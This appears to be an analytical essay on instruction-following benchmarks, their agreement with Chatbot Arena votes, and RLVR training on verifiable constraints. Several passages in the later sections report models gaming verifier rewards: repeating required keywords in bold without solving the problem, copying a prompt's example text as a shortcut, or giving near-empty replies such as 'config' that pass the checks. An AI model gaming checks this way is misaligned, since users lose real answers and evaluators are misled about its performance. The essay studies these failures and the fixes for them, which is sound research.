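RLVR beat DPO by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 points, or about four prompts, on IFBench. The two RLVR versions scored almost the same on IFEval but 14 points apart on IFBench. On new constraints, then, RLVR had little advantage over DPO and the choice of recipe made a large difference, which is roughly the opposite of what someone would conclude from the IFEval scores alone.

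The choice of starting model also made a difference. The team applied RLVR both to finished assistants and to base models, which have only learned to continue text, and had the base models write out their reasoning before each answer.

| Starting model | IFEval after RLVR | IFBench after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (built on Llama 3.1) | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 88.2% | 54.1% |
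| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | 89.1% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 87.8% | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2, assistant | 74.5% | 44.6% |
| OLMo 2, base | 70.4% | 46.6% |

In all three families, the model with the lower IFEval score has the higher IFBench score, though the two-point difference for OLMo 2 could easily be chance. The OLMo 2 assistant matches Tülu on IFBench despite scoring almost 18 points lower on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the pattern to reasoning, which is plausible because a model that drafts its answer first can count and make corrections before giving the final version. But the base models also never went through the assistants' earlier training, so the experiment doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause.

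Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn prompts also raised its single-turn IFBench score from 45.9% to 54.8%, but lowered its IFEval score from 89.1% to 86.6%. Training only on multi-turn prompts lowered the single-turn IFBench score to 34.7%. The paper claims that this kind of training mostly helps in IFBench's multi-turn setting, but its figures for this model show a small drop in that setting, from 71.7% to 68.6%.

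### Small changes to familiar prompts

A model could also have learned the 541 prompts themselves, which is even narrower than learning the 25 templates. In Dong and colleagues' ten-version test, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%. They also reported results for each kind of change. Each of the table's last three columns shows the share of cases in which the model passed the original prompt and all three variants of one kind.

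| Model | Original only | Reworded | Extra constraint added | Setting or request changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% |

Llama passed all four wordings of a prompt 88.9% of the time. It passed one unchanged prompt ten times out of ten 85.6% of the time, so the rate for four identical attempts would presumably have been between 85.6% and 92.1%. Rewording therefore seems to have caused almost no failures beyond Llama's ordinary inconsistency, which is evidence against the idea that it had memorised the prompts.

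Adding a constraint or changing a number hurt performance more. In a pilot study, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around". They tested Qwen3-8B on the resulting 10,944 prompts. It passed many prompts at one limit but failed them at the next, such as "at most 600" and then "at most 610", though no user would consider these different skills. "Around" was the hardest of the three wordings.

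When a model fails one of these constraints, it can often meet it on another try. Qwen3-4B, given three tries at each prompt and a program to pick out any answer that passed, did better than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did with one try. Developers can use the same method in a product if a program can check their constraints, but it requires generating several answers.

Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of prompts. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, slightly lowered its score on the ten-version test. Training on other variants of IFEval's prompts steadily raised it, to above 45%. The team removed exact duplicates of the test prompts from the training set, but many close variants remained. As with IFTrain, training on similar constraints raised the score, but the result doesn't show how far the improvement extends.

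### Instructions that oppose a model's habits

Some instructions require no unusual skill but are hard because they conflict with what a model learned in training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) wrote the instructions in *Inverse IFEval* to go against habits that developers teach through example answers, such as correct spelling, tidy lists and helpful comments in code. One prompt asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks why drivers stop at red lights and requires one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third.

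The benchmark has 506 questions of eight types, and each question is in both English and Chinese. Model judges score the answers. Zhang and colleagues chose the best judge for each type and adjusted its prompt, which raised agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%. The table shows the English scores on four of the types.

| Model | Overall | Deliberately wrong answers | Unusual format | Code without comments | Faulty questions |
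|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 76 | 79 | 68 | 83 | 57 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 74 | 75 | 73 | 84 | 60 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67 | 90 | 47 | 80 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54 | 58 | 58 | 80 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 31 | 45 | 83 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40 | 22 | 22 | 85 | 35 |

Qwen3-235B ranked fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on Inverse IFEval when it answered without reasoning first. Reasoning made a large difference on tasks that required deliberately wrong answers or unusual formats. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it gives a model a chance to detect and override its habitual response.

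That can't be the full explanation, because the same Qwen model without thinking had the highest score in the table for leaving comments out of code, and commenting is supposed to be a trained habit too. Perhaps the habit is weaker, or perhaps "no comments" is an easy rule to follow. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the same model before and after it learned each habit, so they can't show that training caused the failures.

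The last column measures something different. One of its questions is a multiple-choice sum about a television factory, where the right answer is 1,520 but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The model is supposed to point out that no option is right, but the user never asks it to check. A model that picks the nearest option has arguably followed the prompt as written. Thinking also lowered Qwen's score here from 35 to 6, which further suggests that these questions don't belong with the others.

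A model's fall in rank between IFEval and Inverse IFEval could also come partly from the change in scoring, because IFEval uses programs and Inverse IFEval uses model judges. But those judges agree with experts 98% of the time, so a difference of ten places is hard to attribute to them.

### Whether users ask for such things

Few people need some of the constraints that programs can check, such as using only words with a prime number of letters. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived", because many user requests are hard to check. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' work on rubrics, programs could check only 17% of the questions in the comparison with human verdicts.

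Most of the requests in IFBench come from real conversations, and Ai2 defends the benchmark as realistic on that basis. But the researchers added the constraints afterwards. For example, a request for a summary may come from a real user, while the requirement that every sentence end in an emoji comes from the researchers.

Several of the 58 constraints, however, could come from ordinary office work, such as data separated by commas under given column headings, dates written as YYYY-MM-DD, a reply that is only one of the listed options, or an exact template to fill in. The instructions in Inverse IFEval also have real uses. A teacher writing a quiz needs plausible wrong answers, and an editor might want a text with deliberate errors for a proofreading test.

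Zhang and colleagues defend artificial instructions differently, by comparing their benchmark to an IQ test, whose puzzles don't come up in daily life but are still supposed to measure a general ability. Trust in IQ tests is justified because their scores correlate with results elsewhere, such as at school. To justify similar trust in IFBench or Inverse IFEval, we would need evidence that models with higher scores also follow users' own unusual instructions better, and neither paper provides it.

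There is also some reason to doubt that the ability is general. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index in May 2026 but scored below 59% on IFBench. Either it was poor at following precise instructions its users would care about, or the constraints it failed were mostly ones its users never give. Scores for each of the 58 constraints would help show which is true, since many more users would be affected by a failure on CSV data than by one on palindromes.

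## Whether the two kinds of score rank models the same way

If both kinds of benchmark ranked models the same way, a developer could choose a model using whichever was cheaper. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) published the most useful data for checking this in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They gathered scores for 23 models, from Google's Gemma 2 2B to its Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared each benchmark's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. They mainly used Arena's style-controlled ranking of 18 April 2025, but also its ordinary one. The table gives Spearman correlations. For the middle column, they averaged each model's rank on the benchmark with its rank on IFEval.

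| Benchmark | Style-controlled Arena | Same, after averaging with IFEval | Ordinary Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 0.919 | – | 0.893 |
| IFEval, strict | 0.880 | 0.911 | 0.895 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.936 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.816 | 0.900 | 0.727 |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary win rate | 0.761 | 0.891 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 | 0.815 |

(MixEval-Hard consists of questions with known answers, chosen to resemble what people ask online.)

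IFEval predicted human votes better than AlpacaEval, even though AlpacaEval was designed to predict them. IFEval's correlation with the votes was 0.919, and AlpacaEval's was 0.746. With only 23 models, the usual 95% intervals are roughly 0.81 to 0.97 for IFEval and 0.48 to 0.89 for AlpacaEval. Adding AlpacaEval to IFEval raised the correlation only from 0.919 to 0.925. Adding Arena-Hard helped more.

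The scores that Liu and colleagues published for 23 models give a correlation of about 0.63 between IFEval and length-controlled AlpacaEval, and 0.83 between IFEval and Arena-Hard. The two judge-based benchmarks correlate at 0.88. The paper itself doesn't report how well the benchmarks agree. More than half of the disagreement between IFEval and AlpacaEval comes from Meta's Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest IFEval score (92.2%) but ranks 14th on AlpacaEval.

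The agreement also depends on including weak models. Among Arena's 11 top-ranked models, the correlation with Arena falls to about 0.35 for IFEval and 0.38 for AlpacaEval, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is about zero. Eleven models are too few for precise figures, but a developer choosing between good models can't assume that the two kinds of score will agree.

### Why AlpacaEval's correlation fell

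In 2024, Dubois and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena on 38 models, compared with 0.94 without the length correction. A year later the correlation had fallen to 0.746, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance, and the length correction no longer improved it.

About 0.07 of the 0.23 drop comes from the changed standard. Dubois and colleagues used the ordinary ranking because style control didn't exist when they wrote their paper. On that ranking, the 2025 figure is 0.815.

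A narrower range of ability would also lower the correlation, because a benchmark can easily rank a very good model above a very bad one. Suppose the correlation is $r$ over a wide range of models, and the spread of ability then shrinks to a fraction $k$ of its former size while the noise stays the same. The new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

This formula is strictly for Pearson's correlation, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect. Halving the spread would lower 0.98 only to 0.93, and the spread would have to shrink to less than a third to lower it to 0.815. AlpacaEval's adjusted scores in 2024 ran from about 6% for the early model Alpaca 7B to 50% for GPT-4 Turbo, and the 23 models in 2025 ran from 20% to 57%. The range evidently narrowed, but not by two-thirds.

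The choice of models matters in other ways too. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's English ranking. They started with nine models, mostly one from each major family, and later added six newer ones.

| Benchmark | First nine models | All 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MT-Bench | 0.83 | 0.89 |
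| Arena-Hard | 0.86 | 0.45 |

AlpacaEval's correlation was therefore well below 0.98 on some sets of models even in 2024. These figures are very rough, though. Spearman's formula can give the exact value behind AlpacaEval's 0.82 for seven models but not for nine, so two of the nine presumably had no AlpacaEval score. Adding a few models to a small set can also change a correlation a lot, as when Arena-Hard's fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

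The age of AlpacaEval's judge and baseline, both from November 2023, can't fully explain its decline. Arena-Hard used the same judge and an even older baseline, and it still reached 0.905.

Liu and colleagues suggest that their models were stronger than those in earlier studies and therefore harder to rank. The scores fit this explanation. Nine of the 23 models have length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates between 44.9% and 49.2%, although their Arena ranks run from 15th to 74th. With 805 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is up to 3.5 points either way, so AlpacaEval can barely separate these nine. Their IFEval scores range from 75.4% to 90.7% and put them in roughly the same order as Arena.

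The prompts probably contribute to this, since AlpacaEval's are more open-ended and Arena-Hard's are more technical. In a separate experiment on 15 of the models, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with the baseline's in both orders, without explaining its choice. Its verdict changed with the order in 58.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts and 50.7% on Arena-Hard's. They suspect that in many of these cases the answers were too similar or the judge was guessing. Most likely, the changed standard explains some of the fall and AlpacaEval's inability to separate competent models explains much of the rest. Some developers may also have trained their models to do well on AlpacaEval, which would weaken its link with human votes.

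### How style control works

All these correlations use human votes as the standard, but voters may be rewarding presentation. In 2024, the small model GPT-4o mini unexpectedly ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports, from a reading of its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

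LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site adjusts for style. The rating model gets an extra term for each of the four features: length, headers, bold type and lists. If $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of the two models, the chance that A wins becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where $z_k$ is the difference in feature $k$ and $\gamma_k$ is its effect on voters. For length, the difference is

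$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

before a final rescaling that makes the four features comparable. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). A computer estimates the strengths and the style effects together from the votes, and the ranking uses only the strengths. Unlike the regression in AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate length effect for each model, this one assumes that length has the same effect whichever models are competing.

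Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win about 56% of the time. The same difference in lists would raise the win rate less than one percentage point above 50%.

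| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The adjustment shares a weakness with AlpacaEval's, because longer answers may also be better ones. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. Style control also doesn't adjust for refusals, and arguably shouldn't, so it wouldn't correct for votes that Claude lost by declining to answer.

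LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to the number of emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena acknowledges that this analysis is still observational, so it can't rule out that cheerful answers also tend to be better.

### Criticisms of Chatbot Arena

Liu and colleagues say they used Arena for lack of a better standard, and call it imperfect because its data collection is opaque and it may be biased. In 2025, critics made several specific accusations against Arena, which published a reply.

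One accusation is that private testing inflates scores. A company can test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and release the one with the best score. Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high through luck. The critics claimed that this could add more than 100 points. Arena replies that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of noise, and puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the chess scale, 11 points raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 51.6%. Arena also says the effect disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes after its release.

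Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's score, but not a real advantage in pleasing voters. A company that tests 50 versions can find the one whose manner voters like best, and that version will keep its lead. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models, but that depends on whether voters reward what other users need.

The critics also said that large companies get preferential treatment and more data from the site. Arena answers that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It shows the best models more often, whoever made them. The critics reported that training on Arena data improved performance by 112%, but Arena points out that they measured this on Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge instead of human votes. This is a fair objection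 to the number, but it doesn't rule out an effect on votes.

The top of the ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model. This is a good reason to ignore tiny leads, but it barely affects the correlations here, because swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of 23 typically changes Spearman's coefficient by a few thousandths. A consistent bias towards certain companies would matter more, because more votes wouldn't remove it.

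### Predicting votes without measuring preference

The figure of 0.919 does not by itself show that people value what IFEval checks. A more capable model will usually be better at both counting words and explaining economics, so its IFEval score and its votes will rise together even if no voter ever sets a word limit.

If general capability is the only thing that connects the two scores, their correlation is the product of each score's correlation with capability. When both correlate with capability at 0.96, they correlate with each other at $0.96 \times 0.96 \approx 0.92$. This matches IFEval's figure, even though in this case meeting a constraint has no effect on any vote.

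Liu and colleagues also showed that a test can predict Arena votes without using a model's answers to users. Their benchmark, AlignEval, asks a model to pick the better answer in 2,671 pairs written by other models, and scores how well its choices match those of a stronger judge. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as that judge, the scores correlated with Arena at 0.885. Arena users vote on the answers a model writes, so the correlation must come from abilities that help with both judging and writing.

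Comparing models of similar ability provides a rough test. If capability explains the agreement between the two kinds of score, the agreement should weaken among such models, as it did among the top 11. Feuer and colleagues mostly compared versions of the same small Llama model, and likewise found that judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures. But a narrower range of ability also makes real effects harder to detect, so neither result rules out a direct link.

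The 23 models' scores also imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between IFEval and Arena after controlling for capability, as measured by MixEval-Hard. IFEval therefore helps predict votes beyond what a test of knowledge predicts. Voters may care about precise instructions. Alternatively, good post-training might improve both a model's conversational style and its ability to meet word counts, and MixEval-Hard would miss most of that improvement.

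### Separate skills and human votes

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tried to break general capability into parts. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain which scores rise and fall together. If $\Pi$ is the table of scores, the method approximates it as

$$\Pi = \Theta\Lambda^{\top} + \epsilon$$

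where $\Theta$ contains each model's level of each ability, $\Lambda$ contains how much each task depends on each ability, and $\epsilon$ is what remains. Eight abilities were enough to explain most of the variation. Thirteen of the models also had Arena ratings, and the abilities related to those ratings very differently.

| Ability | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
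| Specialist knowledge | 0.65 |
| Understanding long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Instruction-following and truthful writing | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.12 |
| Fine-grained inference and bias | −0.81 |

The 0.25 and IFEval's 0.919 measure different things, so they need not conflict. None of the 44 tasks tests verifiable constraints as IFEval does, and the instruction-following ability depends largely on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Language models proposed the names of the abilities and the team refined them, so the name "instruction following" is weak evidence of what that ability measures. With 13 models, 0.25 is also compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

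Maimon and colleagues suggest that the −0.81 correlation arises because voters dislike cautious, formal answers. A simpler possibility is that old, weak chatbots such as Falcon 7B and Koala happened to do best on these tasks. HotpotQA, an ordinary question-answering test, correlated with Arena at 0.97, higher than any of the eight abilities. That doesn't show that Arena's visitors mainly want answers assembled from Wikipedia articles, and IFEval's 0.919 needs the same caution.

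The study provides good evidence that a single preference score hides large differences between models. Two models with Arena ratings of 1322 and 1316 had quite different strengths, so a user who needs exact figures might do much better with one than the other.

### Agreement about models and agreement about answers

Even a perfect correlation between model rankings wouldn't show that a verifier can pick the better of two answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts, and people say whether they like each answer.

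| | Passed the verifier | People liked, among passes | People liked, among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Weaker model | 60 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The stronger model leads on both scores, so the rankings agree. But within each model's answers, people like those that passed the verifier exactly as often as those that failed. A developer could use the verifier to choose between these two models, but generating several answers from one of them and keeping those that passed would not yield answers people like more often.

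Conversely, if people strongly preferred answers that met the constraints, but every model met them equally often, the verifier would help in choosing answers but not in ranking models. The correlations with Arena are all calculated across models, so they can't show which answers people prefer.

### What would separate the explanations

To find out why AlpacaEval's correlation fell, researchers could score the 38 models from 2024 and the 23 from 2025 using old and new judges and baselines, then compare each ranking with both versions of Arena's ranking. Changing only one factor at a time (the set of models, the judge, the baseline, or the Arena version) would show how much each contributed.

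To find out whether people value constraint satisfaction itself, researchers need votes and verifier results on the same answers. The prompts should come from users who set their own constraints, since people may not care about an artificial one such as a ban on commas. Researchers could then add the verifier's result to Arena's rating model in the same way as length. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the shares of constraints that the two answers meet, the extra term is $\delta(v_A - v_B)$, where $\delta$ estimates how much meeting the constraints affects votes after accounting for each model's strength.

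This would still be observational, because an answer that misses its word limit may have other faults. In a more direct experiment, researchers could take a 50-word answer to a prompt with a 50-word limit, add five harmless words, and ask people to choose between the two versions. They would also need to repeat the comparison with the limit removed from the prompt, since some people might prefer the shorter or longer version anyway. The difference between the two sets of votes would measure how much people cared about the limit.

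## Whether meeting the constraint comes at the cost of the answer

Constraints can make answers worse in two ways. A model that has to avoid commas may explain less, and a model trained to pass verifiers may give thin answers even to prompts without constraints. Ordinary benchmarks can detect the damage from training. Measuring what a constraint does to a single answer is harder, because someone has to judge how good the answer could have been.

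### Training on verifiers alone

When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B on verifiable constraints, they also tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table compares its scores with those of three earlier versions.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
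| Final release | 82.4 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| After DPO, then RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

Training the DPO version on constraints raised its IFEval score by 11 points and cut its AlpacaEval win rate by 12 points, a loss of more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues understate this drop when they write that the training "slightly harms" AlpacaEval. Most of AlpacaEval's instructions contain no constraints like those in the training data, so the training evidently changed how the model answered ordinary requests.

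The size of the loss is hard to interpret without knowing which win rate this is. Pyatkin and colleagues write only "AlpacaEval 2", which has an ordinary version and a length-controlled one. They work at the Allen Institute for AI, whose later report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes changing the judge for its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, so the Tülu figures are probably length-controlled too.

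If so, the correction should have removed most of the penalty for short answers, but it isn't fully reliable. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model's answers vary enough in length for the regression to work. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. That range is half of Tülu's loss, so length could explain part of the loss but probably not all of it.

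The same table shows how one training method can break the agreement between two benchmarks. The first three versions come in the same order on IFEval and AlpacaEval, so their rank correlation is 1.0. The constraint-trained version ranks first on IFEval and third on AlpacaEval. Adding it moves the final release from second to first and the DPO version from third to second, while the fine-tuned version is last on both. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so

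$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.4$$

Four versions of one model are far too few to estimate how well the benchmarks agree in general. Two benchmarks would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the two scores also diverged in the opposite direction for earlier open recipes such as Tülu 2 and Zephyr-β, which did well on AlpacaEval but lagged on IFEval.

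### Rewarding the answer as well

Training a model on the verifier reward can teach it to pursue the constraints and neglect the question, as one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples shows. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, and sets several constraints, including a minimum of 972 words, five uses of "interview", and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model wrote those five words in bold over and over, without solving the problem.

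To discourage this, the team added a reward model. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If an answer passes its only constraint ($V = 1$), its reward is 2 when the reward model scores it above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. An answer that fails the constraint gets 0, even if the reward model scores it highly.

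The model trained this way scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. It avoided most of the AlpacaEval loss, but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Shorter training may also have contributed to the smaller gains, because these scores come from step 1,100 and the paper describes typical runs of 2,000 steps.

If this model replaces the constraint-trained one in the table, the rank correlation is still 0.4, even though the new model scores only two points below the DPO version on AlpacaEval instead of 12. For a developer deciding how to train a model, the size of that drop is much more useful than the correlation.

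In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) got a better result by rewarding an answer only if it passes both the tests of its constraints and a check by a model judge. The judge works out what the user wanted and decides whether the answer provides it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval rose from 72.6% to 83.7%. There was little change in its average on 12 general benchmarks (66.95 to 67.18) or in its score on MT-Bench-101, a later benchmark of conversations (8.39 to 8.42).

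Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts to catch shortcuts. In one, the model must write a blog title in double angle brackets, and the prompt includes the word "title" in brackets as an example. The shortcut is to return the example unchanged. They report that their check reduced the shortcut rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When they trained with only the program-based verifiers, the rate reached 65.74%.

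This is good evidence that training on constraints doesn't have to damage ordinary answers. It is less clear that the compulsory check is better than Pyatkin and colleagues' reward model, because Guo and colleagues used only 3,625 training prompts, while most of the Tülu experiments used 60,000 to 100,000. Lighter training might have caused less damage under either reward. The judge's ability also mattered, since the 7B model's average on the general benchmarks fell by 2.25 points when it acted as its own judge.

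### The same request with and without a constraint

None of these general benchmarks measures how much a constraint harms the answer it applies to. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by removing the constraint from each request and asking GPT-4.1 to rate how well the answer served what remained. On both IFEval and IFBench, the answers of the model they trained got lower ratings after training on constraints than before.

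Yoon and colleagues applied the same idea to frontier models in their October 2026 preprint. They gave the models IFBench requests with and without the added constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the answers from 1 to 10, and response quality is the average of the three ratings.

Every model compared in this way scored highly without the constraint and lower with it. The models that satisfied the constraint most often generally lost the most. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a proper explanation, which the judges scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied with "No." and the digits 0 to 4, which passed the verifier but averaged 2.00 from the judges.

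This suggests that some otherwise strong models may also score poorly on IFBench because they answer the request fully but miss the constraint, while higher-scoring models may meet the constraint but neglect the request. But a pattern across different companies' models can't show causation.

Yoon and colleagues made a closer comparison using three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, constraint satisfaction was higher after RLVR and response quality was lower. The RLVR stage also included other tasks, so training on constraints may not explain the whole difference.

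Yoon and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves, using about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. They had five starting points: Tülu 3 8B, plus two small Qwen3 models that were each trained both with and without reasoning before the answer. The table gives the averages on IFBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge of quality.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
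|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Verifier reward with likelihood correction (CALIF) | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Constraint satisfaction rose and quality fell in all five settings when the model trained on the verifier reward alone. One prompt asks what a piece of Python code does, without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short explanation that met the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

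### Keeping the answer likely

CALIF, the correction in the last row of that table, uses the probability that a language model assigns to an answer. "config" is a very improbable reply to a request for an explanation. By Bayes' rule, for a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is high when the answer meets the constraints, and the second is high when the answer is a likely response to the request alone. The verifier reward is a proxy for only the first.

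Yoon and colleagues measure the missing factor as $\ell$, the average log-probability per token under a frozen copy of the model from before training. In the smallest model without reasoning, verifier training lowered $\ell$ from −1.50 to −5.91, which corresponds to a drop in the geometric mean probability per token from 22% to 0.3%.

Simply rewarding likely answers backfired because repetitive text is very predictable. CALIF instead sets a likelihood range for each prompt. The frozen model answers the prompt with its constraints, which gives a lower bound $\ell_0$, and then without them, which gives an upper bound $\ell_1$. An answer whose likelihood falls between the bounds gets a bonus of 0.1 if it passes at least one verifier. An answer below $\ell_0$ gets only the verifier reward, and one above $\ell_1$ gets no reward.

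The training method compares eight answers to the same prompt. When all eight meet every constraint and none is above the upper bound, only the bonus can make their rewards differ, even though it is tiny next to a verifier reward of 1.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
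| Verifiers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Verifiers plus a direct reward for likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

CALIF preserved quality but lost about two-thirds of the gain in constraint satisfaction. It still did better than the standard way to limit the loss of quality, which is to increase the penalty for moving away from the original model. When that penalty was large enough to restore quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction reached only 23.00.

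A judge can also provide the missing signal. Yoon and colleagues gave the bonus to answers that a larger Qwen model rated above average. Tülu then scored 5.43 on quality and 26.89 on constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 under CALIF. CALIF has the practical advantage of not needing a second model.

### Whether the judge exaggerates the loss

Model judges gave all the quality scores in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The judges' prompt lists depth, with "sufficient detail", as a criterion, and the smallest model's average answer shrank by more than two-thirds. A judge that rewards length for its own sake would have exaggerated the loss in quality.

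The last row of the table is some evidence against this. Rewarding likelihood directly produced by far the longest answers, at 1,677 tokens, and the lowest quality score. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently didn't reward repetition, much as other judges from 2026 penalised padding. But this doesn't show that the judge was fair to concise answers. Under the depth criterion, a correct 50-word explanation might score lower than a 400-word one even if the user would have been happy with either.

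High scores don't guarantee accuracy either. A CALIF-trained model scored 7 for an explanation of relativistic speed that wrongly presents the formula for adding velocities as explaining why time slows down.

A different problem is that the judge rates the answer against the request alone, without the constraint. One IFBench constraint bans all spaces. A judge that isn't shown the ban would treat an answer without spaces as badly damaged text. A model that got better at meeting such constraints would therefore get lower quality scores, even if its content were the best possible.

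Yoon and colleagues' most useful result for both problems comes from prompts where the model met the constraints before and after training. Compliance didn't change on these prompts, so an unfamiliar format can't easily explain a lower score. Average quality still fell by 1.26 points after training on verifiers alone, while it rose by 0.01 under CALIF. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with verifiers alone and 0.28 under CALIF. The loss on prompts that the model already passed is the best evidence that verifier training actually made answers worse, although these answers may also have become shorter.

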